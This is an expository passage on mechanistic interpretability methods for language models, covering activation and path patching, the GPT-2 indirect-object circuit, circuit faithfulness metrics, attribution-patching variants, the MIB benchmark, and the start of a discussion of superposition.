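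Activation patching uses a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a similar corrupted prompt, which doesn't. A researcher can put activations from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the behaviour disappears, or activations from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether it returns. In each case, the researcher can patch either a proposed circuit (a small set of components and connections claimed to carry out the behaviour) or everything outside it, which gives the four tests listed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024).

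The last two columns below show the results of these tests on a deliberately incomplete circuit, which contains only input a of the OR or AND unit. Both inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Prompt | What the researcher replaces | The behaviour should | Only a, OR unit | Only a, AND unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The circuit, with corrupted values | Disappear | Fails | Passes |
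| Corrupted | The circuit, with clean values | Return | Passes | Fails |
| Clean | Everything else, with corrupted values | Survive | Passes | Fails |
| Corrupted | Everything else, with clean values | Stay absent | Fails | Passes |

The circuit is missing a backup part in the OR unit and a part it needs in the AND unit, and no single test detects both omissions. A circuit that is enough to produce a behaviour may therefore not be all the network uses for it, and a circuit whose removal stops a behaviour may not be enough to produce it.

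### Following one route

Replacing a head's output also changes the input of every later component that reads it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes the total effect, which is the change in the model's output when all later components respond, from the direct effect, which is the change when they keep their original values. Indirect effects pass through other components. If the final normalisation also stays fixed, the direct effect of removing a component is essentially what direct logit attribution measures.

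Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, isolates the influence of one head on a chosen receiver, such as a later head or the logits:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and store the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sending head's corrupted output, but hold all other heads at their clean values. Record what the receiver would now get as input.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, give the receiver this altered input, and let everything after it respond normally.

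If the output changes, the receiver uses information from the sender. In this version, the MLP layers between the two can also change, so a "direct" path can still include their computation. Testing every complete path from input to output would be more precise, but Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### The indirect-object circuit

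In 2022 Wang and colleagues used path patching in what they believed was the largest attempt so far to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. The task was indirect object identification, the "John and Mary" completion in which the model should predict "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7 percent for the same model and task, perhaps because its scoring is stricter than comparing two names.

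For the corrupted prompts, the researchers kept the sentence templates but used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. They also computed the averages for mean ablation over these prompts, because averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task.

The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class | What the heads do |
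|---|---|
| Name movers | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name movers | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| S-inhibition heads | Make the name movers attend less to "John", the subject |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | Signal the same repetition by attending to the word after the first "John" |
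| Previous-token heads | Mark that word as following "John", so that induction heads can find it |
| Backup name movers | Copy names mainly when the regular name movers are missing |

The researchers started at the logits and worked backwards. Using path patching from each head to the logits, they found three heads whose replacement sharply lowered the logit difference and two whose replacement raised it. The three gave 59 percent of their attention to the correct name on average. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers computed what each would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. These three heads are the name movers. The other two are called negative name movers because they passed the same test with the sign reversed.

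The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary". A head computes its attention pattern by comparing a query from the current position with a key at each earlier one. By patching the paths into the name movers' queries, the researchers identified four heads in layers 7 and 8 that influence them. When they replaced the signals from all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John". Further experiments separated two signals, one for the repeated name and a stronger one for its position.

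These S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so information about the position of the first had to come from other heads. Patching the paths into their values identified four such heads, two that attend to the first "John" and two that attend to the word after it. Changing the position information in these four heads' outputs lowered the logit difference by at least 88 percent as much as changing it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8 percent of that effect, so the four heads mainly pass on the earlier name's position.

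Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers together, expecting the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Using path patching on the damaged model, they found other heads that had taken over, and they added the eight strongest to the circuit as backup name movers. Only four of these closely resembled the regular name movers.

The circuit contains no MLP layers, and the researchers didn't study their role in detail. The model still performed well after they knocked out any one MLP layer except the first, but knocking out all the MLP layers after the first destroyed its performance.

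### Scoring a circuit

Wang and colleagues define F(C) as the average logit difference between the correct and the wrong name when they apply mean ablation to everything outside circuit C. With M for the whole model, a circuit is faithful if

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. For the 26-head circuit the gap was 0.46, so the circuit retained 87 percent of the model's 3.56.

Faithfulness can't detect missing spares. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, and either alone gives a score of 1. One of them is perfectly faithful, although it is only half of the mechanism. A circuit is complete if it also reacts to damage as the whole model does. For every set K of components taken from the circuit,

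|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the example, let K be the whole of the proposed circuit. Nothing remains of the circuit, so its score is 0, but the model still scores 1 with its other copy. This choice of K tests whether removing the circuit from the model removes the behaviour.

A circuit of 26 heads has far too many subsets to test them all. Removing random subsets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But when the researchers built sets one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, not far below the model's entire logit difference, so the circuit failed the hardest test. They also tried a naive circuit without the backup and negative heads. A search guided by faithfulness alone would have selected this circuit over the full one, because its faithfulness gap was only 0.1 compared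 with 0.46, even though removing whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

The third criterion was minimality, which requires each component to affect the score once some set of other components has been removed. All of them passed, though the weakest changed the score by only about 1 percent of the model's logit difference.

The explanation also predicts that mentioning "Mary" twice will cause mistakes, since it holds that the model relies on detecting repetition. After the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 percent of the time. The rate was only 0.4 percent when the added sentence repeated the subject instead, so the extra length wasn't responsible. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

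### Automating the search

Finding this circuit took a long series of manual patching experiments. In 2023 Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts and the size of the components. ACDC starts with every connection in the network and works from the output towards the input. At each component it replaces one incoming connection at a time with its corrupted value and compares the output probabilities with the original model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If the replacement increases the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the connection permanently, so a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

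The best-known result from ACDC, an automated method, concerns prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these connections linked components of all five types in the circuit they had identified.

The algorithm was less reliable elsewhere. When it maximised the logit difference on the indirect-object task, it missed the negative name movers, since removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds. Results also varied with the corrupted prompts and, in one case, with the order in which ACDC tested the connections. Order can matter in the OR unit, for example, because removing input a doesn't change the output while b is intact, so ACDC discards a. The output then depends on b,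 so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC tests b first, it discards b and keeps a. Both circuits are faithful but incomplete.

### Why removing one part can mislead

The backup name movers compensate for a loss, as the second input of an OR unit does. Wang and colleagues suspected that this came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues also found compensation in a language model with 7 billion weights trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and patched one layer at a time with activations from other prompts.

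For most prompts and layers, a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. The total effect should usually be at least as large, because removing a layer also removes information that later layers use. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted this answer was missing. In the middle layers, where the two responses were strongest, they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

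Replacing an entire attention layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore replaced individual heads in several families of models, using ordinary text in place of a special task. They measured self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is removed, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely between tokens, and sometimes removing a head raised the logit. No fixed correction, such as dividing every ablation result by 0.3, would recover the original contributions.

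Rushing and Nanda attribute a substantial part of self-repair, possibly 30 percent, to the final normalisation. If removing a head reduces the divisor from S to S′, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, losing a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other component compensated for the head. On the tokens where one head in a small model had its largest direct effect, the divisor fell in 91 percent of cases under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation. Zero ablation can therefore exaggerate this form of repair.

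Some layers also oppose each other when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions in which successive layers write. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average similarity between adjacent layers was about −0.2. At that value, if two layers write vectors of equal length, the later one reverses a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. Layers further apart showed no opposition. The pattern was absent early in training and appeared as training progressed.

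Patrawala and colleagues also intervened on layers, and report that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution. Removing a layer would then also remove part of the next layer's correction, so the total effect would again be smaller than the removed layer's direct contribution. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so lessons from its circuits may not apply to newer models.

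A small effect under ablation doesn't show that a component was unimportant in the original run. A large effect is stronger evidence that the model depends on the component, but the size of the effect also depends on how later parts of the network respond.

### When the score depends on the test

Miller and colleagues repeated the evaluation of the indirect-object circuit with different ablation choices. The original score of 87 percent came from mean ablation of whole components at specified token positions. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores. With specified positions, the median was well above 100 percent, so the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Ablating at every position lowered the scores. For whole components, resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Some combinations of these choices produced scores below zero,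 which means the circuit favoured the wrong name.

The score even depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89 percent, but averaging the two percentages, 75 and 200, gives 138 percent. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and the second gave substantially higher scores for their circuit. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score and still fail to explain the model's behavior on many prompts.

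Part of this variation arises because each ablation tests something different. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit should be clear. The program computes what proportion of the preceding characters are "x". One connection supplies only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation, which replaces the connection's activation with one from another input, therefore changes nothing. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit only under zero ablation.

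A mismatch in ablation methods explains one of ACDC's apparent failures. Conmy and colleagues searched with resample ablation but compared the result with a circuit that was correct for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues made the two match, ACDC and two competing algorithms all recovered the circuit perfectly. In the indirect-object task, the choice of ablation also depends on what the circuit should explain. Zero ablation suits a circuit that should include the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation suits one that should explain only which name is output. A faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless the researcher states what the circuit is meant to explain.

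### Searching for sets of parts

If components can replace or depend on one another, researchers need to test them together. The difficulty is the number of combinations: there are about 10¹⁹ ways to choose 14 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, turn this choice into a problem that gradients can solve. Each component i gets a dial mᵢ between 0 and 1, and during the run it takes the value

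(1 − mᵢ) · its own value + mᵢ · its value from the other prompt

At 0 the component is untouched, and at 1 it is fully patched. Gradient descent then adjusts all the dials together to minimise

1/(1 + effect) + λ₁ · sum of mᵢ + λ₂ · sum of mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)

The first term rewards a large joint effect, and the second limits how many components the set includes. The last term is largest when a dial is at 0.5, so it pushes each dial towards 0 or 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ increase during the search, which stops when few enough dials remain above a cut-off, usually 0.5.

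In the main experiments, the effect was a change in gender bias. One prompt begins "The technician told the customer that she", and its counterpart has "he". The researchers compared the probabilities of two continuations, one that makes the technician a woman and one that makes the customer a woman. An effect of 0.2 means that patching the chosen heads raised the ratio of these probabilities by 20 percent. The table shows effects on the WinoGender prompts for sets containing 20 percent of the heads, chosen by the new method, by ranking heads by their individual effects, or by a greedy search that repeatedly adds the best head to the current set.

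| Model | Ranking: effect | Ranking: minutes | Greedy: effect | Greedy: minutes | Dials: effect | Dials: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.201 | 2.8 | 0.224 | 357 | 0.218 | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.175 | 29.4 | Not reported | – | 0.190 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.042 | 13.0 | Not reported | – | 0.046 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.416 | 10.3 | Not reported | – | 0.444 | 1.9 |

The dial method's effect was only modestly larger than ranking's here, and greedy search remained slightly better where the researchers could run it. The dial method mainly saved time. However, ranking heads individually can fail badly, as it did on Llama-3.2-1B. As the ranked set grew from 10 to 40 percent of the heads, its effect fell from 0.450 to 0.366, below the best of 1,000 random sets. The dial method did worse than ranking at 10 percent, with an effect of 0.366, but reached 2.449 at 40 percent.

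These results show that the chosen heads have a large joint effect on a particular measure, but not that they form the circuit behind the model's usual bias, because the search selects the patch that changes the output most and doesn't require the set to be faithful or complete. Gradient descent can also miss the best set, and Yan and colleagues note that it needs tuning. When they put heads and individual MLP neurons into one pool, the search returned almost only neurons. It found useful combinations, including in a model with 13 billion weights, only after they treated each layer's neurons as one component.

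### Many circuits for one behaviour

Better searches might still not lead to just one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined networks small enough to check almost every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could build XOR from simpler logical operations in several ways. For example, it could compute "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a", which give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

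The researchers ran every possible circuit in this network on its own, with all other neurons and connections deleted, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for logical operations that matched the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

They also tried the opposite approach, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They used a stricter test, which swaps internal values between inputs and checks that the network's output changes exactly as the algorithm's would. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches to groups of neurons, including some for each algorithm.

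The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training one network on several logical operations reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. The implications for language models are therefore uncertain, since they are much larger but also have to perform many tasks with the same components. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

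Some of the 85 circuits might fail a completeness test, because the enumeration required only that each work on its own. That wouldn't rule out the 159 matches, which already passed a test based on interventions. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in these experiments, and a network doesn't necessarily use the simplest algorithm available.

These findings undermine the inference that a circuit is how the network produces a behaviour because it can reproduce that behaviour. They do not undermine the results of individual interventions. If patching a head changes an answer, the head affects that answer under those conditions, whatever algorithm the researcher believes it belongs to. A circuit can also remain useful for predicting or controlling a model when other circuits would do equally well. For the indirect-object circuit, the evidence that particular heads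 copy names and transmit positions is therefore stronger than the evidence that those 26 heads, and the algorithm attributed to them, are the only correct account.

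## Estimating many interventions from one backward pass

Activation patching gives direct evidence that a component affects an answer, but each component needs its own run of the network. Researchers often patch each component separately at every token position, which multiplies the number of runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, reads a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these patches at once.

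### A straight-line estimate

Let m be the output measure, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and let n and n′ be a component's activations on the clean and the corrupted prompt. Patching measures m(n′) − m(n), with everything after the component responding to the new value. A Taylor expansion around the clean activation gives

m(n′) = m(n) + (n′ − n) · ∂m/∂n + terms in higher powers of (n′ − n)

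Dropping the higher terms leaves the estimate:

effect of patching ≈ (n′ − n) · ∂m/∂n

A forward pass on each prompt gives n and n′ for every component, and one backward pass on the clean prompt gives all the gradients. These three passes replace the roughly N runs needed to patch N components one at a time. In GPT-2 small, patching every neuron once would take 36,864 runs.

The formula looks like gradient times input with the corrupted prompt as the baseline, but it predicts the result of an intervention, so the estimates don't have to add up to the output. Even a perfect estimate has the same weakness as patching one component at a time, since it shows no effect for either input of the OR unit and only a small effect for a head that has a backup.

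Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching for interpretability in 2022, and earlier researchers had used similar estimates to prune networks. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to rank components by the size of the estimate, then patch the top ones directly, which exposes any that ranked too high. A component whose estimate is wrongly small is never patched, so their work focuses on these false negatives.

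### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same between the clean activation and the corrupted one. This is often false for attention. Suppose a head compares two tokens with scores of 6 and 0, so the softmax gives the first token 99.8 percent of the attention. Patching lowers the first score to 0, and the head's attention to that token falls by about 50 percentage points. But the softmax is almost flat at the clean scores, so the slope there gives an estimated fall of only 1.5 points, which misses 97 percent of the effect.

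AtP*, the improved method of Kramár and colleagues, recomputes the softmax with the patched queries or keys. It then multiplies the actual change in the attention proportions by the gradient with respect to them, so it uses a linear approximation only for the rest of the network. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

The other common error occurs when a component's direct effect nearly cancels its indirect effects. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, patching changes the output by 0.5. If the indirect effect is overestimated by 10 percent, at −4.95, the estimated total is 0.05, which is too small by a factor of ten. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer that carries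 the indirect effect leaves only the direct effect of 5. In a 24-layer model with the whole indirect effect in one layer, the scaled average would be about 0.27. This is still below the true value of 0.5, but it moves the component much higher in the ranking.

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights and counted how many forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than patching components in random order, in blocks, or in random subsets, and AtP* found important components that attribution patching had ranked far too low. The advantage shrank only somewhat when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. Blocking layers helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular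 prompt. They recommend the original estimate for neurons in that setting.

Researchers can also check how large an effect the ranking might have missed. They patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and compare the average result when a given component is in the subset with the average when it is not. A statistical test then gives an upper bound on the largest missed effect. The evaluation covers rankings in one family of models and doesn't measure how closely the estimated effect sizes match the true ones.

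### From components to connections

A circuit also specifies which components influence each other. Syed, Rager and Conmy extended the estimate to connections in 2023 under the name edge attribution patching (EAP). For a connection from sender u to receiver v, the estimate is

(u′ − u) · ∂m/∂(input of v)

The same three passes supply both factors for every pair, whereas ACDC has to run the network again for each of the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small.

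EAP has the same problem with flat regions. Integrated gradients are a general remedy that averages the slope between the two values. In the saturated attention example, the true fall is 50 percentage points. Using a single slope gave a prediction of 1.5 points, while averaging the slopes at scores of 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 6 gives 35.

There are two ways to do this inside a network. EAP-IG-inputs gradually moves all the prompt's embeddings from their corrupted to their clean values and averages each component's gradient over the steps. EAP-IG-activations instead moves the internal activations, one layer at a time. With five steps on a 32-layer model, the first method needs about five passes and the second about 160. Neither fully keeps the guarantees of the original method. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that EAP-IG-inputs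 multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation, although the activation may change by different amounts at each step.

### A gradient from a linearised copy

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the cost at two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient in attribution patching with the coefficient that layer-wise relevance propagation uses to pass credit backwards:

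effect of patching ≈ (n′ − n) · ρ

In software, ρ is the gradient of a linearised copy of the model. The copy computes the same output on the clean prompt, but its backward pass treats some quantities as constants, including the divisor in each normalisation and the ratio between a neuron's output and its input. Where a model multiplies two activations, RelP applies the half rule.

The residual stream with components of 3 and 4 at right angles shows why a fixed divisor can help. The normalised logit is 3/5, or 0.6. If the corrupted prompt changes the 3 to −3, the stream still has length 5, so the logit changes by −1.2, as the fixed divisor predicts. The ordinary gradient predicts −0.77. If the patch instead changes the 4 to −4, the logit stays the same. The fixed divisor is again correct, while the gradient predicts a rise of 0.77. Replacement activations come from a run on a similar prompt,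 so they are often about the same size as the originals. When the size does change, the fixed divisor leaves out that part of the effect.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. A correlation of 1 in the table means the estimates are exactly proportional to the measured effects, apart from an added constant.

| Model | Residual stream: gradient | Residual stream: RelP | Attention outputs: gradient | Attention outputs: RelP | MLP outputs: gradient | MLP outputs: RelP |
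|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

The gain was largest for MLP outputs, where the ordinary estimate was almost useless in two of the GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 small, much of the error came from the first MLP layer, which acts as an extension of the token embeddings and is strongly non-linear. The gain for attention outputs was smaller in most models, and the tests used no special rule for attention.

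The weakest result came from Qwen2 7B, the largest model. A correlation of 0.62 accounts for less than 40 percent of the variation in the true effects, and 0.55 for about 30 percent. RelP still did better than the gradient in this model, but it agreed with patching much less than it did in the half-billion-weight model of the same family. One model and one task can't establish a trend with size, but they do show that good correlations in GPT-2 don't guarantee good ones elsewhere. These experiments compared RelP only with the original attribution patching, so they don't show whether it also improves on AtP*.

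### A common benchmark

Until 2025, most researchers evaluated a new method on tasks and measures they chose themselves. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), standardized the prompts, the counterfactual prompts and the scoring. The tasks are indirect object identification, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark leaves out pairs of task and model that don't make sense to test, such as the colour questions with GPT-2 small, which answers only 6 percent of them correctly.

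Every method ranks the connections. The benchmark then keeps the highest-ranked 0.1 percent, 0.2 percent and so on up to the whole network, and patches everything else with values from the counterfactual prompt. Faithfulness is a fraction here. It is 0 if the circuit does no better than a fully patched model, and 1 if it gives the same logit difference as the intact one. Mueller and colleagues summarise the resulting curve in two ways:

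- CPR is the area under the curve. It rewards circuits that favour the correct answer, and higher is better.
- CMD is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. It rewards circuits that behave like the model, and 0 is best.

A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. The next table gives CMD scores for the three smaller models.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Names, Gemma | Colours, Qwen | Colours, Gemma | Easy science, Gemma |
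|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

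EAP-IG-inputs did best on average over both measures. Ranking whole components did much worse than ranking connections, probably because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing connections, so the circuit reaches its size limit after only a few components.

Exact patching did clearly worse than its own approximations on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it measures connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. The second limitation also applies to EAP, so the smaller sample more likely explains the gap between EAP and exact patching. The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. On that model, EAP-IG-activations ranked a true connection above a false one 81 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for EAP and 28 percent for exact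 patching.

Mueller and colleagues published their CMD scores before RelP appeared. Arora and colleagues later ran RelP on Llama 3.1 and, in an appendix, compared its results with those scores.

| Method, on Llama 3.1 8B | Names | Arithmetic | Colours | Easy science | Hard science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
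| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

RelP and EAP have the same average, and RelP wins outright only on the hard science questions, so these numbers support a weaker claim than their description of RelP as the best attribution method on the benchmark. RelP's row also reports its best variant. The test isn't independent either, since Arora and colleagues had developed the same method at about the same time as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues. On Llama, the two integrated-gradients versions have no clear advantage over EAP, so the extra passes that helped on Qwen didn't help here.

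An open competition in late 2025 was based on the benchmark. According to the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the most effective entries for finding circuits combined several methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable.

### Sending the target backwards

Attribution patching needs a second prompt, and a suitable one doesn't always exist. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a method that uses one forward and one backward pass on a single prompt. Direct logit attribution multiplies what a component writes by the answer token's output vector. Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) carries that vector back through the network, giving each earlier layer and position its own version, called an effective target. Multiplying an activation by the effective target at its position estimates its combined direct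 and indirect contribution.

To move the target back one step, LTP holds the activations fixed and adds up the routes through the module. In an attention head, half of the credit goes to the values that the head copies, and a quarter each goes to the queries and the keys. In an MLP layer, the two factors that the layer multiplies together each get half. LTP takes its treatment of the softmax from AttnLRP, so the two methods are closely related.

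Jantsch and colleagues ranked all attention heads and neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, restored them from the top of the list and recorded the probability of the correct token. They also removed components in the same order and subtracted the probability that remained. On factual prompts, LTP scored 123.5, compared with 81.4 for attribution patching and 92.8 for ranking heads by the size of their activations. A score above 100 means that the selected components made the answer more likely than the whole model did. On indirect objects, ranking heads by activation size scored higher than LTP, at 92.9 compared with 86.9. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that LTP traces the answer token's logit rather than its probability, so it misses any probability gained by lowering the logits of competing answers.

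Across the model's 1,024 heads, LTP's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with those from exact patching on the indirect-object task, and the two methods shared 14 of their 20 top-ranked heads. LTP was three times as fast as patching on short factual prompts and about 42 times as fast on longer passages. All these figures come from the developers' own tests, and the main comparisons did not include AttnLRP or RelP, which require a similar amount of computation.

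### Learning the ranking

All the estimates so far consider one component or connection at a time, while a circuit test removes many together. A method published in September 2026 trains the ranking on that test directly. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give every component a score that starts at zero and repeat four steps:

1. Choose a random budget k, the number of components to keep.
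2. Turn the scores into dials between 0 and 1 that add up to k, using sigmoid(score + c) with c chosen to make the total right.
3. Run the model with each component partly at its own value and partly at its value from the counterfactual prompt, as its dial specifies.
4. Use the gradient to change the scores so that the model keeps its original answer.

If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, their dials are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 with a budget of 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 with a budget of 2. Every dial rises with the budget, so each larger circuit contains the smaller ones, like the Russian dolls the method is named after. Yan and colleagues use similar dials but penalize the number of components. This method replaces that penalty with a random budget, and a single training run covers all circuit sizes.

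The method is also related to the gradient estimates, because the gradient in its first training step is the familiar product of the change in activation and the slope, taken in the partly patched model. One training step, averaged over budgets, gives a form of integrated gradients. Further steps can correct the ranking for interactions between components, but they require many more passes. The researchers ran the methods for 5,000 training steps in their extended experiments.

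Matryoshka attribution ranked first on the benchmark's official leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. This is the best-controlled result among the newest proposals, because the leaderboard uses a test set hidden from entrants. The developers ran the other comparisons themselves, including those on additional tasks and on individual neurons, and tuned the baselines.

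However, the leaderboard score is a CPR, and circuits that behaved exactly like the model would score 1. An average of 5.6 means the circuits favoured the correct answer far more strongly than the whole model did. CMD measures the average distance from 1, so it must be at least 4.6 for these circuits. That is much worse than a random ranking, which gets 0.75 or less. The ranking is very good at finding components that promote an answer, but the score doesn't show that the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. Training on a different objective, such as matching the original output probabilities, might produce more faithful circuits.

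Arora and colleagues note that CPR has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large circuits. They added a measure that emphasises small circuits and counts only how often the correct answer still scores higher than the alternative. Their method had less of an advantage on this measure, beating integrated gradients for some kinds of component and coming close behind for others.

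## Which parts to trace

Attribution can show that neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of a model helped produce an answer. That explains little unless the reader knows what the neuron responds to and what it writes to the residual stream. For years most researchers believed single neurons had no readable meaning, so they trained auxiliary networks to find features and traced those instead. Several studies from 2026 challenge that belief, and a public dispute about it began in October.

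### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. In the best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If a trace attributes part of an answer to such a neuron, the reader can't tell what information the neuron supplied.

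The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts, each concept as a different combination of activations. Suppose these combinations are five arrows of length 1 in a plane, 72 degrees apart. To read a concept back, the network computes how far the current activations extend along that concept's arrow, subtracts 0.31, and sets negative results to zero.

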